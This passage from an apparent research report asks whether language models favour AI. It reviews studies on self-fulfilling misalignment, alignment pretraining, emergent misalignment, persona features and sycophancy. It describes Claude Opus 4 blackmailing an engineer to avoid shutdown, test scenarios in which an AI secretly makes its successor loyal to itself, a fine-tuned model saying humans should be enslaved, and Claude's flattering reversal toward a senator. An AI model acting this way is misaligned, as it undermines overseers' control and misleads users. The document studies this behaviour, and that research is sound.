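Explanations of these leans usually start with the training text, but they reach opposite conclusions. The text includes novels and films about computers that turn on their makers, and long discussions by AI-safety researchers of how real systems might deceive people or seize power, all of which should make a model wary of AI. It also includes press releases, business news and startup blogs, which should make a model favorable. Trabelsi and colleagues suggest favorable text as one possible origin of the leans they measured, though they didn't test this, because public discussion and training data increasingly connect AI with growth and innovation.

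The first prediction also has a version about how models behave. Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who writes as TurnTrout, argued in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025) that a model trained to predict blog posts about AI having bad goals becomes more likely to adopt bad goals. This effect is called self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misaligned" means acting against what the AI's developers and users want. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner calls the effect "pretty hypothetical".

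### How training text portrays AI

Nobody seems to have published a count of how much of a training corpus is favorable to AI and how much is hostile, so both predictions rest on guesses about the text. For example, *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports a remark by the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger that what models learn in pretraining about superhuman AI "appears far more negative". This is an impression, though it may well be right.

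*What's In My Big Data?* (2023) scored the sentiment of sentences containing words for gender, religion and race in several open training corpora, then averaged the scores. Most of the words appeared in neutral or weakly positive sentences, while sentences with "black" were more negative in every corpus. The same method could measure the sentiment of sentences containing "artificial intelligence", although automatic scoring makes mistakes. In *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (2023), a sentiment program rated a headline about a chatbot "that could take your job" as positive, but a human rated it as negative.

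That study covered news headlines, which are only a small part of what models learn from. Most headlines about ChatGPT and AI were positive or neutral, but among those with words such as "job", negative ones were the largest group. An average over all the headlines would have hidden this. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) analyzes newspaper articles and posts from verified Twitter accounts, and for the newspapers it keeps only the text within two sentences of an AI-related term, about 84 words on average. The same rule would make sense for a training corpus, since a long document that mentions AI once is often about something else.

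*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a measurement. To remove text about AI from a corpus, the researchers used a blocklist that flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data. That figure is not the share of training text about evil AI, because the blocklist was much broader. It flagged any document with a term such as "OpenAI", "HAL 9000" or "transformer", which probably included some articles about the electricity grid. It also flagged documents that contained both a word for an intelligent entity, such as "robot", and a word from a list of negative terms. That list included "goals", so the blocklist might have flagged a report on a robot soccer match.

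Tice and colleagues accepted such errors because they wanted to miss as little as possible. They designed the list to catch all 230 test-set examples of misaligned AI or hostile nonhuman beings while flagging less than 10% of the training data, so the figure of 9.30% partly reflects the limit they chose. Some of the flagged text was enthusiastic about AI. One removed article opens by suggesting that AI may be humanity's most powerful tool, then turns to the kinds of AI that developers should avoid.

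### Training the same model on different text

Tice and colleagues used this blocklist to run the first controlled test of self-fulfilling misalignment. They compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), a tiny size by current standards. Each model trained on about 500 billion tokens of general web text, then on about 50 billion tokens from longer and better documents in a stage called midtraining. A full training run cost about $35,000.

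The researchers trained the first model on unfiltered text. For the second, they removed the flagged documents and repeated others to fill the gap. For the third and fourth, they added about 1% synthetic documents, written by other language models, to the unfiltered text. The third model's synthetic documents showed AI systems behaving badly, and the fourth's showed them behaving well.

The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 test scenarios based on AI-safety writing, each with one aligned and one misaligned action. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The misaligned option usually offers the AI some advantage, such as more power or a way to avoid shutdown. For the results in the table below, the researchers told the model in every prompt that it was an AI. They asked each question in eight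 formats, which covered both orders of the answers.

The researchers based the synthetic documents on 2,671 of these questions. For each one, they generated roughly 2,800 documents in which an AI facing a similar situation took the misaligned action, and about as many in which it took the aligned one. The documents included news articles, research papers and film plots. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they test whether the effect carries over to new scenarios.

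The table shows how often each model picked the misaligned action, before and after all the models went through the same post-training. Two of the models were given the bad examples only late in training.

| Text about AI in the training data | Before post-training: matched questions | Before: held-out questions | After post-training: matched questions | After: held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
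| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Misaligned AI added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Misaligned AI added in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 42% | 38% |
| Misaligned AI added at the very end | 74% | 68% | 43% | 38% |
| Aligned AI added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

The good examples had the clearest effect, cutting misaligned choices from 45% to 9% on the matched questions and from 40% to 6% on the held-out ones, so the model hadn't just memorized the answers. But the held-out questions were still AI-safety dilemmas in the same two-choice format, and many of the good examples show an AI considering the bad option and rejecting it.

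Adding bad examples throughout training did much less. The increase was only 6 points on the matched questions and practically zero on the held-out ones. The researchers trained each version once, so a second run might give a different gap. Their error bars reflect differences between prompt formats rather than between training runs.

Filtering reduced misaligned choices by 14 points, which looks like good evidence that ordinary text about AI does harm. One complication is that the unfiltered model had the strongest habit of picking an answer by its position. As in the blind tests of AI-written text, such a habit pulls the score toward 50%. For most prompts, the models picked the first option between 40% and 60% of the time. A model at 60% behaves as if it chose by position in a fifth of cases, so an underlying misalignment rate of 31% would appear as:

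0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 31% = 34.8%

Position could then explain about 4 of the 14 points, leaving most of the gap unexplained. But the filter removed neutral and enthusiastic text as well as hostile text, so the experiment can't show that villains and warnings caused the rest. The filter also left the model knowing little about AI. Its answers to personality questions stayed close to random guessing, which the researchers take as a sign that it had a poor idea of how an AI system should behave.

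### What survived post-training

In post-training, the researchers trained the models on about two million example conversations and then applied preference training. The table's figures for this stage come from tests in which the prompt told the model it was a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant. The model with good examples kept its advantage, at 9% against 34% for the unfiltered one. The advantage also lasted through further training on programming and multiple-choice questions.

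After post-training, the model that had seen bad examples throughout training chose the misaligned action only 21% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that learning about bad behavior early makes it easier for post-training to target. They cite other research with toxic text that fits this idea, but they didn't test it themselves. They can't explain why the same model's rate had already dropped early in midtraining, when the proportion of bad examples hadn't changed.

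Models given the bad examples only late in training scored 42% and 43%, higher than the unfiltered model, even though they were given only about a tenth as many. So more text about misaligned AI doesn't reliably produce a more misaligned assistant. The effect seems to depend on when the text appears in training, and perhaps on what post-training does.

Fiction didn't have an especially strong effect either. In a side experiment, the researchers added public-domain stories rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. These stories had far less effect than the documents about specific dilemmas, possibly because stories spend many words on scenery and plot, and a small model may not generalize from a fictional companion to a task like designing a successor. Nobody tested the effect of adding only novels about murderous computers, which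 is what the popular worry is about.

### Did science fiction teach Claude to blackmail?

Anthropic has made the best-known claim of this kind. In a fictional test scenario, its model Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down in up to 96% of runs. The company said it believed the behavior originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, according to a statement quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. The technical post, *Teaching Claude Why* by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), is more cautious, saying that the model "most likely learned" the behavior through science fiction, as quoted in Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026).

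The version of Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* for general readers reports that misaligned behavior fell only slightly when the company ran a reduced form of its post-training on a smaller model. This suggests the behavior was there before post-training, but doesn't identify the texts responsible. The company also trained a model on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution (a description of the character and values it wants Claude to have). The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and in a related experiment, models that started out better aligned stayed better aligned through further reinforcement learning.

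That is good evidence that text about well-behaved AI can improve conduct, in a much more capable model than the ones Tice and colleagues trained. It is weaker evidence about what causes bad conduct, since a remedy can work even when its absence didn't cause the problem, as aspirin does for headaches. The training also combined stories with constitutional documents, so the 46-point drop can't be credited to the stories alone. Commenters on the LessWrong post *Claude is now alignment pretrained* point out that this training took place after pretraining, which makes it more like the late additions in Tice and colleagues' experiment than a rewriting of the whole corpus. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) intervenes from the start by adding first-person reflections on values to about 10% of pretraining documents.

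### Predicting bad behavior is different from disapproving of AI

None of these experiments measured whether a model favors AI. Tice and colleagues say their scenarios measure how a model predicts that an "AI assistant" character will behave. They also gave the questions to GPT-5.2, which picked the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when answering as a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, and 99% of the time when asked what a misaligned AI would choose. The model had the same knowledge in both cases, and neither score measures whether it would say that AI is good for society.

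The effect on a model's estimate of extinction risk is also hard to guess. Examples of trustworthy AI might make the model more optimistic and lower its estimate. But the same documents are full of AI systems with an opportunity to deceive someone or escape control, so they might make such dangers seem more likely. The estimate might also stay the same, since the added text had little effect on broad personality traits such as agreeableness, and post-training removed most of the differences in darker traits such as narcissism.

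The models are public, so researchers could find out by giving them some of the questions from earlier studies. They would ask each version for the probability of an AI catastrophe and whether AI will do more good than harm, then ask the second question about a comparison technology such as biotechnology. For the good-or-harm question, the effect of the added text would be:

effect = (AI score − biotechnology score) with the added text − (AI score − biotechnology score) without it

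If this number were near zero for the model whose misaligned choices fell by 36 points, then a model's predictions of how an AI assistant behaves could change a great deal without its approval of AI changing. A large positive number would mean that the two are connected. The researchers should also ask the questions without telling the model that it is an AI, because a model might describe itself as trustworthy and still predict bad behavior from other systems. Models this small would probably need a two-choice format for most questions, with the answers shown in both orders.

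The synthetic documents are about deception and shutdown, so there is no particular reason for them to change a model's career advice or its estimate of what a machine-learning engineer earns. Nobody appears to have tested the business explanation by making enthusiastic business writing about AI 1% of the training text and checking whether salary estimates and top-five lists change.

### Post-training as a second source

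The training text may not cause every lean. Trabelsi and colleagues also point to post-training and to the instructions that tell a model it is an AI assistant. On their account, people who rate answers may prefer ones that sound helpful, ambitious or agreeable, and "study AI" sounds ambitious. They add that text written by models gets into later training data, which could reinforce the pattern. One could also imagine that training an assistant to stay calm makes it give lower estimates of catastrophe. These explanations of how models treat AI are all conjecture, but researchers have tested similar ideas on other subjects.

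Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, followed one open model, OLMo 3 7B, through each stage of its training. They used 4,442 requests of the form "choose a random popular butterfly". If the model gave the same answer at least 20 times out of 30, they counted it as biased. Then they put the same choice into 30 everyday situations, such as picking a butterfly for a birthday invitation, and multiplied two rates:

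depth = share of direct answers that give the favorite × share of reworded answers that give it

A bias with a depth above 0.40 counted as deep, and the rest were shallow. "Monarch" had a depth of 1.00 × 0.93 = 0.93. When the model picked a random number, its most common choice was 42, with a depth of 0.73 × 0.13 = 0.09.

| Stage of OLMo 3 7B | Deep biases | Shallow biases |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 9.8% | 8.0% |
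| After training on example conversations | 10.8% | 25.0% |
| After all post-training | 12.6% | 38.9% |

Most of the deep biases were about as common before post-training as after it, while the shallow ones multiplied. The deepest biases also matched the pretrained model's top answer 62% of the time, compared with 21% for the shallowest. The same may not hold for advice, since picking a butterfly at random is very different from advising someone on a degree. If it does, rewording the questions more thoroughly than Trabelsi and colleagues did could help show where the AI recommendations come from. If a model still puts AI first when asked what a niece who likes languages should study, the preference probably came from pretraining. If AI drops out of the answer, post-training is the likelier source.

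Post-training seems to matter more than pretraining for geopolitical bias. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) tested the common assumption that models inherit this bias from the corpus, and concluded that it enters in post-training. So even a lot of slanted text in the corpus doesn't show that a model's lean comes from pretraining.

The claim about agreeable answers has some support too. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) measured how often models change an answer because of a misleading cue, such as the user suggesting a different answer. Four of the five pretrained models changed their answers only about 0.2% to 4% as often as their post-trained versions. So an assistant might praise AI to a user who sounds excited about it, when its pretrained version would not. This can't directly explain the top-five lists, because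 those questions never mentioned AI and gave the model no opinion to agree with.

Recommendations may come from both pretraining and preference training. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, every pretrained model already showed a shift between the brands it named and the brands it recommended. Preference training strengthened this shift. The brand recommended afterward had been the pretrained model's second choice in only two or three of the 26 product categories, so the training didn't simply promote the runner-up.

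Tice and colleagues' experiment provides a small test of whether telling a post-trained model that it is an AI assistant changes its behavior. On the held-out questions, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 29% of the time without a description of itself and 39% of the time when told "You are an AI assistant". For the filtered model, which had seen little text about AI, the same sentence changed the rate by only one point. We would expect this if the word "AI" brings in associations from the training text, but the effect doesn't appear in every model. Telling Llama 2 7B that it was an AI assistant lowered its rate from 43% to 26%. These scores, too, measure conduct, and no published test shows that telling a model it is an AI makes it recommend AI more.

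A gap between an assistant's views and the public's doesn't have to come from the corpus, because post-training can also change how closely a model matches people. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compared models' behavior with people's in psychology experiments and found that post-trained models matched people less well than pretrained ones did. The difference grew from 0.02 standard deviations in the Qwen2 family to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, which is still small.

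The two sources are also becoming harder to separate. Earlier post-trained models filtered Qwen2.5's pretraining data and wrote some of it. A habit that began in one assistant's post-training could therefore turn up in the next model's pretraining data, and a researcher who found it there might wrongly attribute it to text from the internet.

### How one corpus can produce both answers

The two predictions at the start of this section conflict only if a model averages everything it has learned about AI into one attitude. If the model draws on different training passages for questions about extinction and questions about careers, both predictions could be right.

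Some invented numbers show how strong this effect could be. Suppose 90% of the passages about AI in a corpus are enthusiastic business writing and 10% are worried writing about safety. Human extinction comes up in 0.1% of the business passages and 30% of the safety passages. Among passages about AI and extinction, the share that comes from safety writing is then:

(0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.001) = 97%

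Suppose career advice comes up in 5% of the business passages and 0.1% of the safety passages. By the same calculation, 99.8% of the passages about AI and careers are business writing. A model trained on this corpus could give a worried answer to one question and an enthusiastic answer to the other, even though nine tenths of what it learned about AI was positive. The worried answer might also include a number from a survey of AI researchers.

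This account fits the results on risk and careers, but it is still a hypothesis. Tracing an answer to its source is hard even with open data. Vo and colleagues searched OLMo 3's example conversations and could trace only a small fraction of its favorite answers to a specific example, and pretraining data is far larger.

Someone could test this explanation with filters narrower than the one Tice and colleagues used. Removing only the safety writing should change a model's risk estimate and leave its career advice mostly alone, while removing only the business writing should do the reverse. If either filter changed both answers, that would suggest the model relies on the same assumption for both, perhaps that AI is going to be very powerful.

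## How persona, wording and the user change the answer

Training makes some answers about AI more likely, but a model's answer can still change if the user gives it a role to play, rewords the question or mentions their own opinion. Few studies have tested these effects on questions about AI, so some of the evidence comes from questions about climate policy and general politics, and applying it to AI is an inference.

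### Assigned roles

A model told to answer as a technology investor will presumably sound more enthusiastic about AI than one told to answer as a safety researcher or as a translator worried about losing work. But nobody seems to have published a comparison of such roles on questions about AI, so we don't know how much the answers would differ, or whether the default assistant's answers are closer to the investor's or the researcher's.

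The closest evidence is about politics. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) used 450 policy dilemmas in five areas, including technology. Models read a short news item with evidence for both sides and commented on it in up to 200 words. A panel of three models, two of them also being tested, scored each comment from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). Telling five of the models to play a left-wing, centrist or right-wing American substantially changed their starting positions. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026) found that assigned personas also changed models' answers about the environment. A role would probably affect answers on AI policy too, but a left–right score can't show whether it would make them more or less favorable to AI, since people on both sides can be wary of AI.

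A role can also turn a question about AI into a question about the model itself. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses prompts about whether an organization should replace its AI system with a new one. The prompts cast the model as either the system facing retirement or a neutral adviser. If the model defended the old system only when cast as that system, it would be favoring itself rather than AI in general, because the replacement is also an AI.

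### A villain's enthusiasm for AI

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, got extreme pro-AI statements from a model without training it on any opinions about AI. They fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. When asked afterward for philosophical thoughts about AIs, the model gave answers such as "Humans should be enslaved by AI."

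Across eight test questions, 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. The figure for GPT-4.1 was about 50%. These percentages don't show how often the models favored AI, because only one of the eight questions asked about AI directly. Betley and colleagues call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow task leads to harmful behavior in unrelated areas.

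The fine-tuned model's other harmful answers suggest that its pro-AI answers came from playing a villain. The model also praised Nazi ideology and suggested a hitman to a user who was tired of their husband. Valuing AI more highly wouldn't give it a reason to recommend a hitman, but playing a villain would, and a villainous computer can be expected to want power over humans. A control experiment supports this reading, because the same insecure code did not make the model broadly misaligned when the user in the training examples explicitly asked for it, for instance for teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the misalignment depends on the intent the model perceives behind the assistant's answers.

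Other researchers have looked for this villain inside the models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a "toxic persona" feature, a pattern of internal activity that can be strengthened or weakened to make the model more or less misaligned. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did the same with features in four open-weight models. Strengthening single features made well-behaved models misaligned in up to 62% of answers. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text connected with those features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports finding the persona's internal representation before any harmful fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning probably brought out a character that the model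 had already learned.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) offers a rival explanation, linking the effect to a breakdown in the model's ability to keep its characters apart. It proposes adding a second training goal that preserves how the model answers questionnaires in different roles. If the assistant still turned toward harmful characters with this goal in place, the breakdown wouldn't be necessary for the effect.

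On either account, a statement in favor of AI can come from a character other than the usual assistant. This doesn't explain the pro-AI lean in answers about careers or salaries, which appeared in ordinary assistants. Recommending a degree in machine learning is also very different from wanting AI to rule the world.

Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a pretrained model that had not been trained as an assistant, and it too gave misaligned answers. But it responded to every ordinary question by writing code, so they placed the questions inside a small web application. This may have affected its answers, because a pretrained model's output depends heavily on the text around the question.

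### The wording and format of the question

Two polls by Opper suggest how much wording can change an estimate of AI risk. In each, Opper asked a panel of about 50 models for the probability of a catastrophe from advanced AI. The first prompt asked for an estimate based on reasoning about the state of AI and of safety research, and Opper summarized the answers as 10% to 20%. The second told the models to build their own mathematical model and not to use anyone else's estimate, and Opper reports a median of 21%. DeepSeek V3.2 rose from 10–20% to 64%, while Grok 4 rose only from 10% to 12%. Single answers vary a lot by chance, so the wording may not have caused all of DeepSeek's jump.

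The AI researchers' mean estimate was 16.2%. The models in Kauk's study looked optimistic by comparison, while an answer of 21% would look pessimistic. But Opper's question also covers disasters short of extinction, which should raise the estimate. In the first poll, GPT-5.1 put the risk of a catastrophe by 2100 at 10% to 20% and the risk of an existential catastrophe at 7% to 12%.

The instruction to calculate didn't always produce a real calculation. GPT-5.5 pro reported a risk of 1%, the lowest of the answers quoted here. Its formula multiplies a base rate of danger per unit of computing power, the amount of computing power, a 5% chance that safety measures fail and a 20% chance that the failure is catastrophic. It then adds up the risk over 30 years in which computing power grows by 30% a year:

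total hazard = 10⁻⁹ × 10⁶ × 0.05 × 0.20 × (e⁹ − 1) / 0.30 = 0.27

probability = 1 − e^(−0.27) = 24%

The model wrote 0.01, but its own inputs give 0.27. Other models adjusted their results, although the prompt told them not to. Grok 4 multiplied its factors to get 7.8%, then raised the answer to 12% for unspecified "black-swan" scenarios. Trinity Large Thinking calculated 10.6% but reported 7%.

A verbal scale would have hidden most of these differences. According to Opper, all 49 models that answered the second question agreed that the risk was "non-negligible", which covers both GPT-5.5 pro's 1% and DeepSeek's 64%.

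Forced choices also lose information. The answer to Opper's earlier question about pausing AI opposed a moratorium but recommended regulation. A yes-or-no test would count it as favorable to AI, but a reader of the full text might call it cautious. Fu and colleagues object that many tests of models' politics use closed questions, which don't fully capture how a stance adapts to what the user has said. Their test uses open answers, but these have to be scored, and judges can disagree. The three judging models ranked the ordinary answers very similarly, with correlations of at least 0.91. They agreed much less about how far an answer moved once the prompt included both the user's identity and opinion (correlations of 0.38 to 0.76).

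The wording of a yes-or-no question can reverse a model's apparent lean. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports research on moral dilemmas in which models favored inaction more strongly than people do and also leaned toward answering "no", which people did not. If this carries over to AI policy, a model asked whether governments should pause AI development would tend to say no and seem to favor AI. Asked whether development should continue without a pause, it would also tend to say no, but would seem to oppose AI. On agreement scales, the risk is the opposite, a bias toward agreeing, so researchers can't correct for both biases by subtracting a fixed amount.

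Some of the prompts about replacing an AI system are worded as whether to retire it and others as whether to keep it, which guards against both habits. Researchers could also use an existing questionnaire such as ATTARI-12, a 12-item scale about AI that includes reversed items. *Hybrid Panels* (Romberg, Gummer and colleagues, 2026) measured Germans' attitudes with this scale. It also warns that models' survey answers are sensitive to wording and tend toward the socially desirable.

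Even an instruction about format can change a model's answers. When Betley and colleagues asked their fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer in a format used for code, it gave misaligned answers more often. These answers seemed to become more common as the format got closer to that of the training examples.

Researchers have paid much less attention to the language of the question. Kauk questioned models only in English, as did Bojić and colleagues. Since attitudes toward AI differ between regions, text in different languages may well express different views. A model could pick up those differences, or post-training could smooth them out. Nobody seems to have asked models the same questions about AI in many languages.

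### Current rules and proposed rules

Whether a policy already exists may also affect a model's answer. University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) describes a study of climate advice in which models approved 70% of plans already in place but only 34% of new ones. People have a similar tendency, known as status quo bias.

In an example from ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), a political staffer asks whether to make wind turbines pause during bird migration, which would give up 1% of the emissions they save. The chatbot advises against it. When the pause is already policy and the staffer asks about repealing it, the chatbot advises keeping it, even though the trade-offs are the same.

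The researchers wrote 24 such dilemmas and varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100%. Using two framings, they gave each of six models 4,800 prompts and collected 28,800 answers. A separate AI model sorted the answers into "proceed", "backtrack" and "unclear", and one of the researchers checked a sample by hand. Differences between the models accounted for only 6.2% of the variation, so the habit seems to be widespread. Two newer models from 2026 also showed it.

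None of these dilemmas was about AI. If models show the same habit in dilemmas about AI, its effect on their apparent lean depends on what is already in place.

| What the question is about | Described as a proposal | Described as already in place |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that restricts AI | The model tends to reject the rule and seems to favor AI | The model tends to keep the rule and seems wary of AI |
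| A new use of AI | The model tends to reject the use and seems wary of AI | The model tends to keep the use and seems to favor AI |

If the Waterloo percentages applied to a rule requiring companies to have outsiders test their models before release, 34% of answers would support the rule as a proposal and 70% would support it as current law. A researcher who used only the proposal wording would conclude that models oppose regulating AI, while one who used only the current-law wording would conclude that they support it. The average is 52%, so the models would have almost no lean on the rule itself. Calling it a proposal would lower support by 18 points from that average, and calling it current law would raise support by the same amount.

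Some preference for existing rules is reasonable. Companies may already have paid to comply, and a rule that has operated for years without trouble has a record that a proposal lacks. These reasons would justify some difference between the two answers, but probably not 36 points when the prompt describes the same trade-off.

Status quo bias may not extend to personal advice. The Waterloo researchers found no strong sign of it in advice on recipes or home heating, and they call their evidence on electric cars tentative. There is therefore little basis for using it to explain the advice models give on AI degrees or careers.

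### Agreeing with the user

Assistants also adjust their answers to the person asking, a habit known as sycophancy. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) offers a strict test for it. A model is sycophantic if it normally takes one side on a question with no right answer, but switches when the user asks the same question and states a preference for the other side without giving any argument.

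The best-known example involving AI policy is less clear-cut. On March 19, 2026, according to IBTimes UK, US senator Bernie Sanders posted a nine-minute video of a conversation with Claude. Sanders asked about a moratorium on AI data centers. In the exchange quoted by Techdirt's *Bernie Sanders “Interviewed” A Chatbot To Expose AI’s Secrets* (2026), Claude said a moratorium had some benefits but preferred strict rules on data collection. Sanders objected that AI companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars to stop such rules. Claude replied, "You're absolutely right, Senator. I was being naive about the political reality", and called a moratorium a pragmatic response. Six days later, Sanders's office announced a bill for a moratorium.

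Techdirt treats the reversal as plain sycophancy. Under the strict test, it wouldn't count as sycophancy, because Sanders gave a reason, and a good adviser may change a recommendation after learning that it is politically hopeless. But his reason applies to a moratorium too, since companies that can block privacy rules would presumably spend at least as much to block a ban on building data centers. Claude's quoted reply doesn't mention this obvious objection, so agreeableness seems the more likely explanation.

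Masnick, who writes for Techdirt, then interviewed Claude after telling it that the aim was to show how silly such interviews are. Claude described its concession to Sanders as the result of social pressure. Each interviewer got an answer that suited the point they were making. Neither conversation was a controlled test, and nobody outside Sanders' team knows whether Claude received other prompts or special instructions before the video.

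A model's answer may change with who the user is said to be, even if the user states no opinion. Gizmodo reproduces a post in which Claude was asked about AI and data collection. It told "Sanders" that the collection was vast and told "Trump" that it was mostly harmless. This was one person's informal comparison, and repeated runs might have shown a smaller difference.

Fu and colleagues tested these two influences separately in 13 models. Some models reacted more to the user's stated opinion and others more to a description of the user's political identity, and a strong reaction to one didn't predict a strong reaction to the other. When the prompt contained both, the answer usually shifted by less than the sum of the two effects. Assigning the model a role changed its initial answer but had little effect on how much the user could shift it. If the same is true for questions about AI, telling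 an assistant to answer as a skeptical safety researcher would make its answers more cautious on average, but they would still become more favorable to AI when the user was enthusiastic.

Some model stances are easier to change than others. In *Echoes of Agreement* (2025), arguments for or against a claim changed models' stances significantly, and some models switched sides on topics such as punishment and civil obedience. The models hardly moved on a claim that one's own race is superior. Even accurate answers may be unstable. Euronews' *Can we trust AI to guide climate policy?* (2026) covers a report in which models answered about 90% of climate questions accurately in English but quickly gave in when users pushed back. Answers about a data-center moratorium could be even easier to shift, because the question has no correct answer.

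Sycophancy doesn't necessarily make people's views more extreme. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that talking to an AI on average made people's choices less polarized, and more accurate where there was a right answer. Making the model more sycophantic made the drop in polarization smaller. According to the paper, the result could be different on topics closer to people's identity. AI policy may be becoming one of those topics.

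The larger problem for measuring a lean is that users aren't a random sample of the public. Enock and Margetts' survey showed that regular chatbot users tend to be keener on the technology. An assistant that is neutral in a test but agrees with its users might favor AI in practice, because many of its users are enthusiasts.

### Whether such a movable answer is a lean

Fu and colleagues conclude that a model's political stance is not a fixed trait. One could go further and argue that a model has no lean on AI if its answer can change when it is given a role, when the question is reversed, or when the user is a disappointed senator.

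This objection is probably right for some questions, namely those where ordinary rewording moves the answer by more than the lean itself. If support for an AI rule really did move from 34% to 70% when "proposed" became "current", it would be meaningless to say that models favor or oppose the rule without giving the wording. In other cases the wording changes the size of the lean but not its direction. In Trabelsi and colleagues' study, for example, AI appeared in most of the top-five lists under every phrasing.

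Most people ask the default assistant questions in everyday words, without assigning it a role or asking the same question in reverse, so they never see the full range of answers a model could give. If the assistant usually recommends AI, that can influence many decisions, even if another prompt would have produced different advice.

Users often reveal how they feel about AI when they ask a question. Before asking what to study, one student may say they are excited about AI, and another that they are afraid it will take their job. The model's answers to them could lean in opposite directions, and testing the default persona with one neutral question would miss this.

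## A study that could settle the question

Bojić and colleagues gave people and models the same questions about AGI but didn't ask about any other technology. Trabelsi and colleagues compared AI jobs and degrees with similar ones outside AI, but they used records rather than people's opinions. A single study could ask people and models the same questions about both AI and comparable subjects, while varying the wording, persona and language.

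### Questions in matched pairs

The study needs questions about all five things a lean could be about. It should pair each question about AI with one that differs only in its subject.

| Object | Question about AI | Matched question |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Will AI have a positive effect on our way of life in the next 20 years? | The same question about biotechnology |
| Danger | How likely is AI to cause human extinction? | The same question about engineered viruses |
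| Field | Should this student choose a degree in AI? | The same question about a degree in biotechnology |
| Work | How good is this summary, which an AI wrote? | The same summary, attributed to a simple template program |
| Decision-maker | Should a doctor or an AI decide who gets a scan? | Should a doctor or a printed checklist decide? |

The last pair is probably the weakest, because people may see a checklist as a doctor's tool and an AI as a replacement for the doctor. But the two halves of a pair don't have to be equally good or dangerous, because people would answer both too, and the study would compare the gap in the models' answers with the gap in people's.

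The Eurobarometer, the European Commission's opinion survey, already asks people in the EU what effect they expect several technologies to have over the next 20 years. In 2021, 61% expected a positive effect from AI and 86% from vaccines and the fight against infectious diseases, according to LINO's *Europeans strongly support science and technology* (2021). In the 2024 survey, the figure for vaccines was 77%, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Latest Eurobarometer survey shows strong support for science and technology among Europeans* (2025). The figure for AI had fallen to 55%, the lowest mentioned in Trust-IT Services' *The role of science communication in the EU*.

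AI lost six points and vaccines lost nine, so the gap between them narrowed from 25 points to 22. A model that still gave the 2021 answers would lean six points toward AI when compared with people's current view of AI alone, but three points away from AI when compared with the current gap. The researchers should therefore survey people at about the same time as the models, in several countries, and give both the same answer options.

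### The central measure

The study's main result would be a difference of differences:

adjusted lean = (models on AI − models on the other technology) − (people on AI − people on the other technology)

Here is an invented example with ratings from 1 to 5:

| | AI | Other technology | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 3.8 | 3.9 | −0.1 |
| People | 3.0 | 3.3 | −0.3 |
| Models minus people | +0.8 | +0.6 | +0.2 |

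The simple gap between models and people is 0.8 points, but the models are also 0.6 points more positive about the other technology. Three quarters of the gap therefore reflects a more positive view of technology in general, and the adjusted lean toward AI is only −0.1 − (−0.3) = +0.2 points.

Even the remaining 0.2 might come entirely from how the models use the rating scale, not from a lean toward AI. Earlier research cited in *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) found that models' survey answers vary less than people's. Models might also rate different technologies more alike than people do. Suppose people rate four other technologies 3.3, 3.6, 3.9 and 4.2, and the models rate them 3.9, 4.0, 4.1 and 4.2. Whenever people's rating drops by 0.3, the models' rating drops by only 0.1. People rate AI 0.3 below the lowest-rated of these technologies, so the same pattern predicts that the models would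 rate AI 3.8, which is the rating they gave.

Comparing AI with only one other technology can't reveal this problem. At least some of the questions should cover four or five technologies, so that the researchers can check whether AI departs from the pattern of the others.

### Separating the subject from the wording

Replacing "AI" with "biotechnology" changes a question's wording as well as its subject, and models can react to almost any change in wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they kept the gender the same and paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time, so the 14.9% can't be attributed to gender alone.

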